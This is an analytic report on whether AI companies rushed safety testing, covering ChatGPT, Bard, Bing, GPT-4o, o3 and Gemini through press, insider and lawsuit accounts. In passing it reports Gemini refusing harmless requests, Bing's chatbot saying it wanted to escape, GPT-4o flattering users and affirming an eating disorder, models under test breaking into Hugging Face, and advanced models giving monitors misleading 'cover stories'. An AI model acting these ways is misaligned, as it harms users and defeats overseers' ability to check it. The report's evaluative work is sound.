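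*Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2012) compared Firefox versions from before and after the switch to faster releases. Users did not encounter significantly more bugs after release, and Mozilla fixed bugs faster, but crashes came sooner after the user started the program. An extended study, *Understanding the Impact of Rapid Releases on Software Quality* (Khomh, Adams and colleagues, 2015), found much the same. Both studies compare one product before and after a change, so anything else Mozilla altered at the time could have contributed to the results.

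Evidence that rapid releases speed up bug fixes is mixed. Mäntylä, Khomh and colleagues (2013), in *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*, noted that another study had found bugs were fixed more slowly under rapid releases. Even the study that found faster fixes had shown that developers fixed a smaller proportion of the bugs. da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of Switching to a Rapid Release Cycle*, examined how long finished fixes took to reach Firefox users. The backlog had priority in traditional releases, while issues that developers had dealt with in the current cycle had priority in rapid ones. The paper concluded that rapid releases may not be a "silver bullet" for getting fixes to users quickly.

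The most relevant evidence comes from a 2015 extension of the study by Mäntylä and colleagues, which analysed 312,502 runs of 1,547 mostly manual Firefox tests. Under the traditional schedule, testers ran the whole set before a release. Under the rapid schedule, with its shorter cycles, they tested more continuously but chose a narrower range of tests, concentrating on the features most likely to have broken.

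That adaptation worked partly because each Firefox release changed only a small part of a large program. It is harder to apply to a new frontier model, because training can alter behaviour in areas nobody meant to change, so testers cannot be sure which old results still hold. Small updates to an existing model are more like Firefox releases. Mozilla's staff also knew every release date well in advance and could reorganise their work around it. Testers cannot do this when a company brings a launch forward by two weeks because of a rival.

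Mozilla could also tolerate some missed bugs in Firefox because users noticed crashes quickly and it could send everyone a corrected version. In the drug study by Downing and colleagues, the first safety problem took a median of 4.2 years to emerge. AI models can have both kinds of fault. Users soon complain about a chatbot that gives absurd answers, and the developer can often patch it. But nobody may notice for a long time that a model is helping a few people do something dangerous. If the company has let the public download the model, it cannot recall the copies.

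## Insider accounts of 2022 and 2023: ChatGPT, Bing and Bard

Most testing records are private, so much of the early evidence about rushed AI launches comes from employees. Some spoke to reporters anonymously in early 2023, and others gave interviews under their own names, a few of them years later. Reporters also obtained emails, screenshots and a recording. The accounts concern three chatbots that opened to users within four months: OpenAI's ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023 and Google's Bard in March 2023.

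### ChatGPT: two weeks' notice

Roose (2023), in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, reported that an OpenAI executive told staff in mid-November to release a free chatbot in two weeks. The company had spent the year preparing GPT-4, a stronger model, and planned to release it in early 2023 along with a few chatbots. According to people with inside knowledge, some executives feared that rivals would release chatbots first, and thought that quickly releasing one based on an older model would bring in feedback for improving the new one. ChatGPT launched 13 days later. OpenAI declined to comment on this account.

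Participants who later spoke openly put more weight on learning from users. In The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), researchers Liam Fedus and Christina Kim recalled that some colleagues wanted to wait for a more polished product, especially after seeing other companies' chatbots fail. John Schulman, a co-founder, cast the deciding vote for an early release, and chief executive Sam Altman also pushed for one. Both thought it was important to get AI into people's hands quickly. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, gave a similar reason in *Nick Turley*, a podcast interview with Rachitsky. The team wanted to see what people would do with an open-ended chatbot, and expected to collect the data after the holidays, then wind the service down.

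The Verge also mentions the fear of competitors, but credits it to Roose's newspaper, so its report is not independent evidence. Forbes, as quoted by Willison (2025), reported instead that OpenAI shelved the chatbot in the autumn, then revived it in November after more specialised products failed to catch on inside the company and image generators such as Stable Diffusion set off a boom in AI. Fear of rivals probably contributed to the date, since insiders described it within about two months of the launch. If so, OpenAI was responding to launches it expected, like the lab in the worked example with a prize. But the wish for feedback alone could have led to an early release, and the accounts do not show which motive mattered more.

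Accounts also differ on who set the date. Turley remembers saying the team would ship in ten days, while The Verge reports that Schulman made the final call with two weeks of November left. Mark Chen, now OpenAI's chief research officer, said on the company's podcast that there was still "a real decision the night before" about whether to launch. In all these accounts, the last stage took two weeks or less. Kim said much of the system existed by then but had not been tested for security vulnerabilities, so the team spent much of the sprint on red-teaming.

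ChatGPT was a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) that software developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year. Schulman said that testers had tried earlier versions of the chatbot for a few months. OpenAI also gave trusted users early access, and its own staff and outside groups tried to make the model misbehave. In what Schulman called "limited evaluations", ChatGPT seemed a bit more factual and safer than other models. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said GPT-3.5 also produced all the unwanted outputs they found.

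ChatGPT is therefore a weaker example of compressed testing than the two-week deadline suggests. The final preparations were hurried, but the team thought the standard it had set for earlier models was high enough, and the interviews do not suggest the team lowered it. However, according to a report quoted by Willison (2023), many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not realise the launch had happened.

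OpenAI's reasoning resembled a relative assessment, which can miss risks that arise when a model's users change. GPT-3.5 had reached the public mainly through other companies' software, but anyone could use ChatGPT for free on a simple website. In an internal poll, most staff predicted 10,000 to 50,000 users. ChatGPT passed a million within five days, and school districts soon banned it because of AI-written homework.

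Longer testing would probably have found little that OpenAI did not already know. The main faults were invented facts, bias and vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what it should refuse. Leike said the team knew before the release that jailbreaking was possible, and Agarwal said it had not completely missed the jailbreaks that users found. More time could still have helped if OpenAI had spent it fixing these faults. But OpenAI had shared the prototype with only about 50 friends and family members, and it would have needed a larger trial to learn how schools would cope with mass use. A staged rollout could have served as that trial while limiting the number of people affected.

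### Google's "code red" and Bard

Google had been slower to release chatbots. It announced one called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, three people with knowledge of the process told The New York Times (*In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*). ChatGPT's success changed the company's priorities within weeks, and by December 2022 its leaders had declared a "code red". Chief executive Sundar Pichai decided to prepare a set of AI products immediately, according to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023). Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, had to win over the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of normally cautious executives.

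A recording reviewed by The New York Times supports the claim that the pressure came from the top. In it, Jen Gennai, who directed Google's Responsible Innovation group, tells staff that Walker told the council, "This is the company priority", and then, "Let's get in line". Gennai also said that some executives had promised to maintain safety standards.

Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted, according to an internal presentation that reporters reviewed. The presentation also described a fast-track process called the "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who check products for fairness and ethics to approve AI products more quickly. *Are we racing toward AI catastrophe?* (2023) reports that Altman called Google's response to ChatGPT "disappointing" and promised that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful.

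Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reports that the new priority affected one set of standards for releasing products. Google scored products' readiness in several categories. At a meeting in December, Gennai said that a product might be able to launch with 80 or 85 per cent on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, although child safety would still require 100 per cent. Lower thresholds can bring a launch forward even if testing takes as long as before.

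Google announced Bard in February 2023. *Chatbots Got Big—and Their Ethical Red Flags Got Bigger* reported that Bard's first demonstration included a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope. Alphabet, Google's parent company, then lost about $100 billion in market value according to IT Brew (2023), or $120 billion according to AI News (2023). The error is better evidence of careless publicity than of short model testing, because the public could not yet use Bard and someone could have checked that one answer in minutes. The loss gave Google a reason to check its advertisements, but perhaps also to hurry, since critics took the wait for a public version as a sign that Google was behind Microsoft.

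Before releasing Bard, Google asked its employees to try it. One called it "a pathological liar", according to screenshots that Bloomberg saw. Others reported that its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash, and that its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. Nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message in February that called Bard "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

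The most serious allegation concerns a risk assessment that two members of Gennai's team wrote that month. The table lists the main claims, the evidence for them and the replies.

| Claim | Evidence | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Employees warned of false and dangerous answers | Screenshots and internal messages, reported by Bloomberg | Gennai said that further training, guardrails and disclaimers made Bard safer |
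| Two reviewers recommended blocking the launch | Two anonymous people, in The New York Times | Gennai said that reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to release an experiment |
| Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks | The same two people | She said that she corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks |
| Gennai overruled the reviewers | Anonymous people, in Bloomberg | She said that she passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited launch |
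| Google told safety and ethics staff not to get in the way | Current and former workers, in Bloomberg | Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority |

Gennai therefore did not deny changing the document. The dispute is over whether the changes made the risks look smaller, and comparing the two versions would settle it. Google called the product an "experiment". Employees told Bloomberg that leaders expected the public to forgive an experiment's faults, and Gennai gave the same label as the reason the reviewers had no say in whether to launch.

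Longer testing would probably not have changed the outcome, because employees had already found serious errors and reported them to the company. In the earlier formula, the weak point was the chance that Google would act on a finding. However, Google kept working on Bard, so the screenshots do not show how often the released version gave dangerous advice. Some employees also told Bloomberg that the safety checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

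Fortune's *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* quotes later remarks by Pichai on what Google would have done without ChatGPT. He said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", and that it had not yet reached a releasable level. Bard opened less than four months after ChatGPT, so Google may have launched close to the date it would have chosen anyway, even though his remarks sound like an admission that competition brought the launch forward. The recording and the presentation are better evidence of an effect on testing, because they show managers speeding up reviews in response to a rival.

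### Microsoft's Bing and the long conversations

Microsoft's AI push began before ChatGPT existed, though ChatGPT's success may have added urgency. According to The New York Times, chief executive Satya Nadella previewed OpenAI's newest model in the summer of 2022 and then pressed every product team to adopt AI. He was open about the rivalry with Google. Neuron Makers' *Code Red* recounts that he told a reporter on launch day, "I want people to know that we made them dance". The remark establishes a competitive motive, but not that Microsoft cut any tests.

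Most evidence of cuts comes from anonymous employees. In documents from about May 2022, ethicists and others at Microsoft warned that the technology behind a planned chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. In October, the company moved most of its Ethics and Society team to other groups. The few who remained joined daily meetings with the Bing team as it raced to launch the chatbot. Five current and former employees said Microsoft did not consistently enforce its AI guidelines. Three people involved in the work said ethics experts could not find out what data OpenAI had used to train its systems.

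Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, disputed this account. She said that experts from across the company had worked on Bing and that key people had access to the training data. Microsoft laid off the rest of the Ethics and Society team in mid-March, but Crampton said hundreds of employees still worked on AI ethics.

In March 2023, a month after Bing's launch, Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote in an email that it was an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things that the company could fix later, and that the difference between winning and losing was sometimes a matter of weeks. The much-quoted email was seen by The New York Times. Because Schillace sent it after the launch, it is evidence of how one executive thought about speed but doesn't establish why Microsoft chose its February date.

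The chatbot's faults, by contrast, are public. It told Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it was in love with him (Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*). When another user pointed out that Bing deleted its past conversations, it said this made it feel "sad and scared" (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft had opened the preview to selected people in more than 169 countries, according to its post about the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*. The company found that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or push it away from its intended tone (TechSpot, *Microsoft on what it learned in the first seven days*).

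Within days, Microsoft limited users to 50 turns per day and five per conversation, counting a question and its reply as one turn. It soon raised the conversation limit to six turns and let users choose between more precise and more creative answers. The company did not withdraw the chatbot, and HeraldNet's *Worse than wrong, Microsoft’s ‘Sydney’ is too convincing* reported that it did not answer when a columnist asked whether it would do so for further testing. The column also recalls Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft shut down after 16 hours in 2016 because users had led it to post racist and misogynistic messages. Microsoft said then that it should test AI in public "with great caution".

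Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab". An earlier user complaint is some evidence against this. On 23 November 2022, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney, whose replies included "You are irrelevant and doomed". Mollman could not verify the replies, and Microsoft did not comment on them. The company confirmed that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature it had begun testing in India in late 2020, and said that those tests had informed its work on Bing. The Indian version used earlier models, so its fault may have had a different cause. If the complaint was genuine, though, Microsoft had a warning more than two months before the launch.

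Microsoft's figures also suggest that an ordinary trial could have found the fault. About 1 per cent of conversations in the preview had 50 or more messages. If trial users had behaved similarly, a sample of 300 conversations would have had about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that long. Not every long conversation goes wrong, but testers could have deliberately held dozens of them in a few days. Another month of testing with short questions about search results would probably have missed the problem.

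Of the three cases, Bing is therefore the clearest example of a fault that better testing could have prevented. The remedy was quick and inconvenienced few users, since Microsoft said that the vast majority found their answers within five turns. It is less clear that haste caused the gap in testing. According to OnMSFT, Microsoft said it "didn't fully envision" people using the chatbot for social entertainment, so a team with more time might have made the same mistake. Microsoft (2023) defended the preview as a way to learn from real use before expanding access, and limited access did reduce the number of people who encountered the fault.

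### Practices since 2023

These launches took place before system cards and safety frameworks became common. Two Google employees told Bloomberg that the company's AI ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary in 2023, although some sensitive areas and cloud products required a review. Turley said in 2025 that OpenAI now develops product features as fast as it can but puts frontier models through red-teaming, a system card and outside review. This is the company's own account, but the process is much more formal than the one the 2022 ChatGPT team described.

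Developers also now have far more material for realistic tests. In November 2022 OpenAI had only a few months of trial conversations with its chatbot, and it launched partly to collect more. A developer can now use past conversations to simulate a new model's deployment. If Microsoft had been able to do this with long conversations, it might have seen Bing's behaviour in advance.

Safety frameworks might not have stopped any of these launches, because they mostly cover severe dangers such as help with biological weapons. Bard's false answers and Bing's hostile tone would probably fall below their thresholds. Competitive pressure has also continued. In December 2025, as Google's Gemini gained on ChatGPT, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and delayed other projects, including advertising, to improve the chatbot.

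## Insider and tester accounts since 2024: GPT-4o, o3 and after

By 2024 OpenAI had a safety policy called the Preparedness Framework and a team to test its models for catastrophic risks, which it defined as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. GPT-4o, which handles text, images and sound, was the company's first big chance to apply the framework. Within two months of the launch, employees told reporters that the team had been rushed.

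### GPT-4o: one week for one set of tests

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's developer conference. In *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI*, Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) reported, based on anonymous sources, that OpenAI knew Google would preview a similar model at the conference and chose the date to draw attention away from it. OpenAI says that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model.

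In July 2024, The Washington Post described the testing in a report that the Sun Journal reprinted. Three people said some members of the safety team felt pressure to speed through the new tests to meet the launch date. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before this testing began. The team did the tests in one week, despite complaints from employees. One of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process."

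A representative of the preparedness team confirmed that the testing took one week and admitted that the timing was "squeezed", but said it was long enough to complete the tests. This admission is the best evidence that OpenAI compressed the testing, because it comes from someone who was defending the work. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and would allow more time in future.

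The team had also prepared for the short window. In April the representative agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o the team had already tested. The team spent the last few weeks before the launch on dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the company's leaders, that it would have little time for its review.

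These preparations make a week of testing less alarming than it sounds, because much of the setup was already done. They also make the party look less reckless, because OpenAI expected to launch some version of GPT-4o whatever the tests found. But under this plan, a bad result would change the version OpenAI launched without delaying the launch, and the plan could work only if the team found the problem beforehand.

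Kahn and colleagues gave a harsher account. One source said that teams had nine days for the safety assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day. This may be the same period as the "single week" in the other account. Safety teams pleaded for more time with Murati, who had sometimes delayed earlier launches for this reason but said that this date could not change. When GPT-4o launched, the team had preliminarily judged it safe but had not finished or verified all the tests.

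After the launch, according to the same source, a safety researcher found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion, the ability to change people's views or get them to do something. OpenAI had rated this risk "medium", but the researcher told colleagues it might be "high", a level at which the company had said it would not release a model. OpenAI replied that the later tests had a methodological flaw and did not reflect the model's actual risk. It added that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely. This is weak evidence about persuasion, because people may not notice when a chatbot has manipulated them.

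Outsiders cannot tell whether the researcher or OpenAI was right without seeing both sets of tests. If the researcher was right, the result came too late for the fallback plan. But more time before the launch might have produced a false alarm if OpenAI was right, and the team would have needed still more time to investigate it.

In the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI dates external red-teaming from early March to late June 2024. This is compatible with the account of a single week of testing because the two describe different tests.

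| Testing | When | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| External red-teaming | Early March to late June | Voice conversations |
| Preparedness team's tests of an earlier version | Before the final tests | The version held in reserve |
| Preparedness team's tests of the launch version | About a week, shortly before 13 May | Catastrophic risks, mostly from text and images |
| Further persuasion tests | After the launch | Whether the "medium" rating was too low |

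The model that OpenAI launched in May worked with text and images, but the new voice feature was still to come. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reported that continuing safety tests had delayed voice until the autumn. The red-teamers therefore had about ten weeks before the launch and six weeks after it, but they spent that time mainly on voice, which most users did not yet have. OpenAI hurried the catastrophic-risk tests of the model that would compete with Google's for attention, but took longer to test voice.

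### The Raine lawsuit

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April following months of conversations with ChatGPT. *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint*, filed that October, alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that chief executive Sam Altman moved the launch up to 13 May 2024 after learning the date of Google's event. It also alleges that the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming.

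The complaint attributes the claim of a single week of testing to "reports" and repeats quotations from the Post, so it is not independent evidence for that claim. It goes further than the press accounts on two points. It says that OpenAI had planned months of evaluation, which neither the Post nor Kahn and colleagues reported, and that Altman refused more time, whereas Kahn and colleagues said Murati did. A test plan from early 2024 would settle the first point, and messages between the safety teams and managers might settle the second.

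The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats the allegation about the single week and the quotation about the party. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, citing whistleblowers to argue that the company rushed from one release to the next with too little testing. These lawsuits add little evidence about the GPT-4o schedule if they rely on the same few press reports.

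Even if the schedule was exactly as the Raines allege, the single week of testing is hard to connect to Adam's death. That week's tests covered dangers such as help with biological weapons, not bad responses to a distressed teenager. Adam began using ChatGPT in September 2024, four months after the launch, so OpenAI had time to run more tests and fix the model. The company also updated GPT-4o after its release, including in April 2025, so Adam may have used a different version from the one it tested that week.

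The Raines also blame deliberate choices. Their complaint alleges that five days before the launch, OpenAI replaced a rule that ChatGPT must refuse to discuss self-harm with an instruction to stay in the conversation without encouraging self-harm. If managers wanted that behaviour, longer testing would have helped only by changing their minds. But the Raines also allege that the rushed schedule left OpenAI too little time to find contradictions in its rules.

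Their evidence about the kind of testing is stronger. The complaint cites GPT-4o's results from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a later model. In tests of how it handled requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on single messages but 73.5 per cent in conversations with several turns. Some of that gap may come from harder questions, but OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Extra weeks of single-message tests would not have exposed this weakness. Bing's chatbot had shown a similar one in February 2023, so OpenAI had reason to test long conversations before launching GPT-4o.

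The case has not been resolved. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered 13 lawsuits, including the Raines', to be coordinated, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the litigation as continuing. The coordinated cases share discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence. That could make OpenAI's test plans and messages from early 2024 public, although courts can keep such documents confidential.

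### o3: days instead of months

OpenAI's next major launch, the September 2024 preview of o1, a model trained to reason through problems, brought similar complaints. A source told Kahn and colleagues that Altman wanted a quick release largely to impress potential investors, and that the company overruled teams who thought the model was not ready. The post-training team was still refining o1 weeks after its release, although it normally finishes that work beforehand. Two members of the OpenAI board's safety committee said the company had evaluated the model rigorously and delivered it safely. If the source is right, companies can hurry to compete for funding even when no rival has set a launch date.

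In April 2025 the Financial Times reported on tests of o3, a stronger reasoning model that OpenAI hoped to release as early as the following week. Goldbach's *Need Longer AI Testing Time* reproduces the article. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said it had become less thorough, with too little time and too few resources. Some testers had less than a week with o3, compared with six months for GPT-4 before its release in 2023. People familiar with the matter blamed competitive pressure, and one person testing o3 called the hurry "a recipe for disaster".

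OpenAI did not deny that testing had become shorter, but said that automated tests and other efficiencies had reduced the time it needed. The two sides agree that testing took less time, but not on why or whether the tests became worse. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) repeated the main claim but credited it to the Financial Times, so it does not independently confirm it.

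The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the change, because it sets GPT-4's whole six-month testing period against the "less than a week" that some testers had for o3. As the GPT-4o case shows, one set of tests can last a week while another lasts months. A fairer comparison would count the hours that the same group of testers spent on each model.

The article's most direct evidence that time matters comes from a GPT-4 tester, who said that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. The article did not say what the capabilities were or why they took so long to find. A one-week test would have missed them if testers needed those two months to learn how to elicit them. But a short test with the right people and the right version might have found them if the delay came from a specialist joining late or the capabilities first appearing in a later checkpoint. Testers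 of o3 could also reuse methods that had worked on GPT-4.

OpenAI had also committed to testing fine-tuned versions of its models for misuse, such as helping to make a virus more transmissible. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done only limited testing of this kind, on an older and less capable model, and had never published such results for o1 or o3-mini. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* added that the o3-mini safety report mentioned a fine-tuned GPT-4o solving one biological task, but gave no results for newer models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that without these tests companies could be underestimating their models' worst risks.

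OpenAI replied that there was no agreed recipe for fine-tuning tests and that it was confident its methods were the best it could use. It did not say that it had run the missing tests. Unlike most insider claims, the claim that these tests were missing can be partly checked, because anyone can look for the results in OpenAI's published reports. The reason they were missing is less certain, since such tests are expensive and OpenAI may have been saving money as well as time. It later ran a fine-tuning test on gpt-oss.

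The last complaint was that OpenAI tested earlier checkpoints and then updated them before release, which a former member of its technical staff called bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the released models. Its own safety reports refer to "near-final" versions, so the tested and released models did differ, but nobody outside the company could tell whether the differences mattered.

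### Outside testers and worried staff in 2026

More than a year later, outside testers made similar complaints about the whole industry. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some had far less time with models before release, sometimes days instead of weeks. It did not give the number of testers or name the companies that had cut their time.

Testers also said that they often share a single, usage-limited connection to the model. If five groups share it equally during a five-day testing window, each gets only one day's worth of use.

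Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that outside testers get short windows and limited access because companies grant that access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. If he is right, a company might offer only a few days even when it isn't racing a rival, because nothing forces it to offer more. Testers who depend on a company's goodwill may also keep their complaints to themselves, so public accounts could understate the problem.

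A longer testing window just before release would not address dangers that arise earlier. The week before the article appeared, OpenAI's models undergoing safety testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, argued that a misaligned model could cause harm during training or internal tests. Some evaluators therefore want outside testing to begin during training.

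Mills (2026) reported on 24 November in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. The report drew on more than two dozen sources, who described debates about whether to deploy future models only internally and whether to train new ones at all. Some employees feared that executives would put profits before safety.

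The companies had not released the models and might still decide not to, so this is not evidence of compressed testing. It does raise doubts about how much extra testing time would achieve. The sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave monitors a misleading "cover story". If a model can deceive testers, running the same test for longer may reveal little, and they would need to use the extra time to develop better methods.

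OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed pre-training a recent model to improve security. It also pointed out that keeping a model internal does not make the model safe.

A company may also leave a model unreleased for reasons other than danger. In August, Anthropic said that "Model 2", one of its stronger models, was among many exploratory versions it never intended to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's staff were already using it heavily for coding and other work.

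Insiders also see these models run with resources that most users lack. *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) estimates that one research run at Anthropic produced about ten times as much text in 36 hours as the most generous consumer plan would allow. Employees may therefore be right about what a model can do with those resources but overestimate what most users could do with it. Parekh also suggests that employees' warnings may be the next best way to slow the industry if governments do not act. Some employees may speak out for that reason, although this would not make their warnings false.

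### Who speaks to reporters

People who think a launch went badly have more reason to contact a reporter than people who think it went well. If 40 people tested a model and only four thought the testing was rushed, those four would still outnumber the three critics in the Post's report. OpenAI had close to 1,800 employees by October 2024, so eight critics could be a tiny minority of the company or a large part of a small testing team.

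Other critics stay quiet out of fear, so the number of people who speak to reporters is a poor guide to the number who are worried. Kahn and colleagues' sources asked for anonymity because they feared breaking non-disclosure agreements. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to free staff from such agreements so that they could warn the public about risks.

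Agreement between articles can also mislead, because reporters may have spoken to the same people. Kahn and colleagues said they had confirmed parts of an earlier Wall Street Journal account of GPT-4o with multiple sources of their own. But the sources in these articles are anonymous, so readers cannot tell how much they overlap.

Some critics had a stake in the argument. Jan Leike, who wrote after the GPT-4o launch that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", soon joined Anthropic, a competitor. Some staff who stayed at OpenAI thought the colleagues who were leaving worried too much about safety, and hoped for fewer conflicts without them. Such loyalties probably affect a judgment like "reckless" more than a factual claim that testing took a week, which the company can check against its own records.

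A staff survey could reduce selection bias if it reached everyone who tested a particular model and if an outside body ran it so that employers could not identify critics. General questions about pressure to ship would reveal little, because most software teams work to deadlines. It would be more useful to ask testers when they got access, which planned tests they dropped, and whether they asked for more time and got it. A low response rate would still leave wide uncertainty. If 20 of 40 testers replied and 15 of them said they had dropped tests, the share among all 40 could be anywhere from 38 to 88 per cent.

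## Companies' own explanations of failed launches: Gemini images, a GPT-4o update and Llama 4

Companies know their own test plans and dates, so their accounts of failed launches can answer questions that anonymous sources cannot. Google published an account in February 2024 and OpenAI published one in spring 2025, both after users had found obvious faults. Meta never published one for its Llama 4 models, but it responded to accusations about them. None of the three blamed a shortage of time or a rival's launch. Their statements suggest instead that Google and OpenAI left out the tests that mattered, and that Meta advertised a test result from a model it did not release.

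### Gemini's images of people

At the start of February 2024, Google added an image generator to Gemini, the chatbot formerly called Bard. Users soon found that it depicted Nazis as racially diverse and produced non-white figures when asked for popes or medieval Vikings. Many critics, mostly on the political right, called this bias, and a sell-off cut Alphabet's market value by $90 billion, according to *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). About three weeks after the launch, Google stopped Gemini from making images of people.

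In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) named two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people when a user asked for, say, a football player, but had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also, over time, become far more cautious than Google intended, and refused harmless requests.

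The first fault may have come from an attempt to fix an earlier one. Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025), which summarises an investigation by Wired, reports that early prototypes of both Bard and the image generator produced racial stereotypes. If the tuning was a response to those stereotypes, Google's early testing had worked, but it did not test the correction well enough. Prompts about football players and dog walkers would not have exposed the new fault, because a range of people is a good answer to them. A tester could have tried 50 prompts that named a historical setting in an afternoon, and these would have exposed the fault quickly, as they did for ordinary users.

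Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, came closer than Raghavan to blaming the launch process when he told an audience in San Francisco that the failure was "mostly due to not thorough testing". He could have meant that Google spent too little time on testing or that it tried too few kinds of prompt. Brin added that Gemini was already at least 80 per cent better on "the test cases that we've covered". Like the original testing, that figure is limited to cases Google had thought of.

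Chief executive Sundar Pichai called the responses "completely unacceptable" in a note to staff, which NPR obtained and Michigan Public (2024) published. He promised structural changes, new product guidelines, better launch processes, and stronger evaluations and red-teaming. The promise of better launch processes implies that the old process had failed to catch the fault, but not that anyone had rushed it.

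Competition may still have contributed. Google had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT little more than a year earlier, and Wired titled its article "Inside Google's Two-Year Frenzy to Catch Up With OpenAI". This makes it plausible that Google hurried, but it does not show that the company brought this feature forward, and neither Raghavan nor Brin mentioned a competing launch.

Six months later, on 28 August 2024, Google's *New in Gemini* announced that images of people would return over the following days with a newer model, Imagen 3, first for paying users in English. 9to5Google (2024) reported that Google told users it had improved its evaluation sets, red-teaming and product principles. Gemini still would not generate photorealistic images of identifiable people, or any images of children.

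If Google had found the fault in January, it could have launched the generator with images of people switched off, which is how it ran the feature for the six months until August. Even a company in a hurry could therefore have acted on a warning just before launch without delaying the whole product.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI's account of its failed update is much more detailed. After launching GPT-4o in May 2024, the company kept changing the model's personality through further post-training. An update it began releasing on 24 April 2025 made the model sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that when a user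 pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT supplied them.

The problem came from how OpenAI trained the update. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company initially assessed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

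OpenAI describes several checks that a candidate goes through before release.

| Check | What it covers | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat quality and personality, on prepared datasets | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | How the model seems to experienced staff in conversation | Some testers felt that it was slightly "off" |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI mentions no warning |
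| Small trial with users (an A/B test) | Ratings, preferences between versions, and patterns of use | Favourable |

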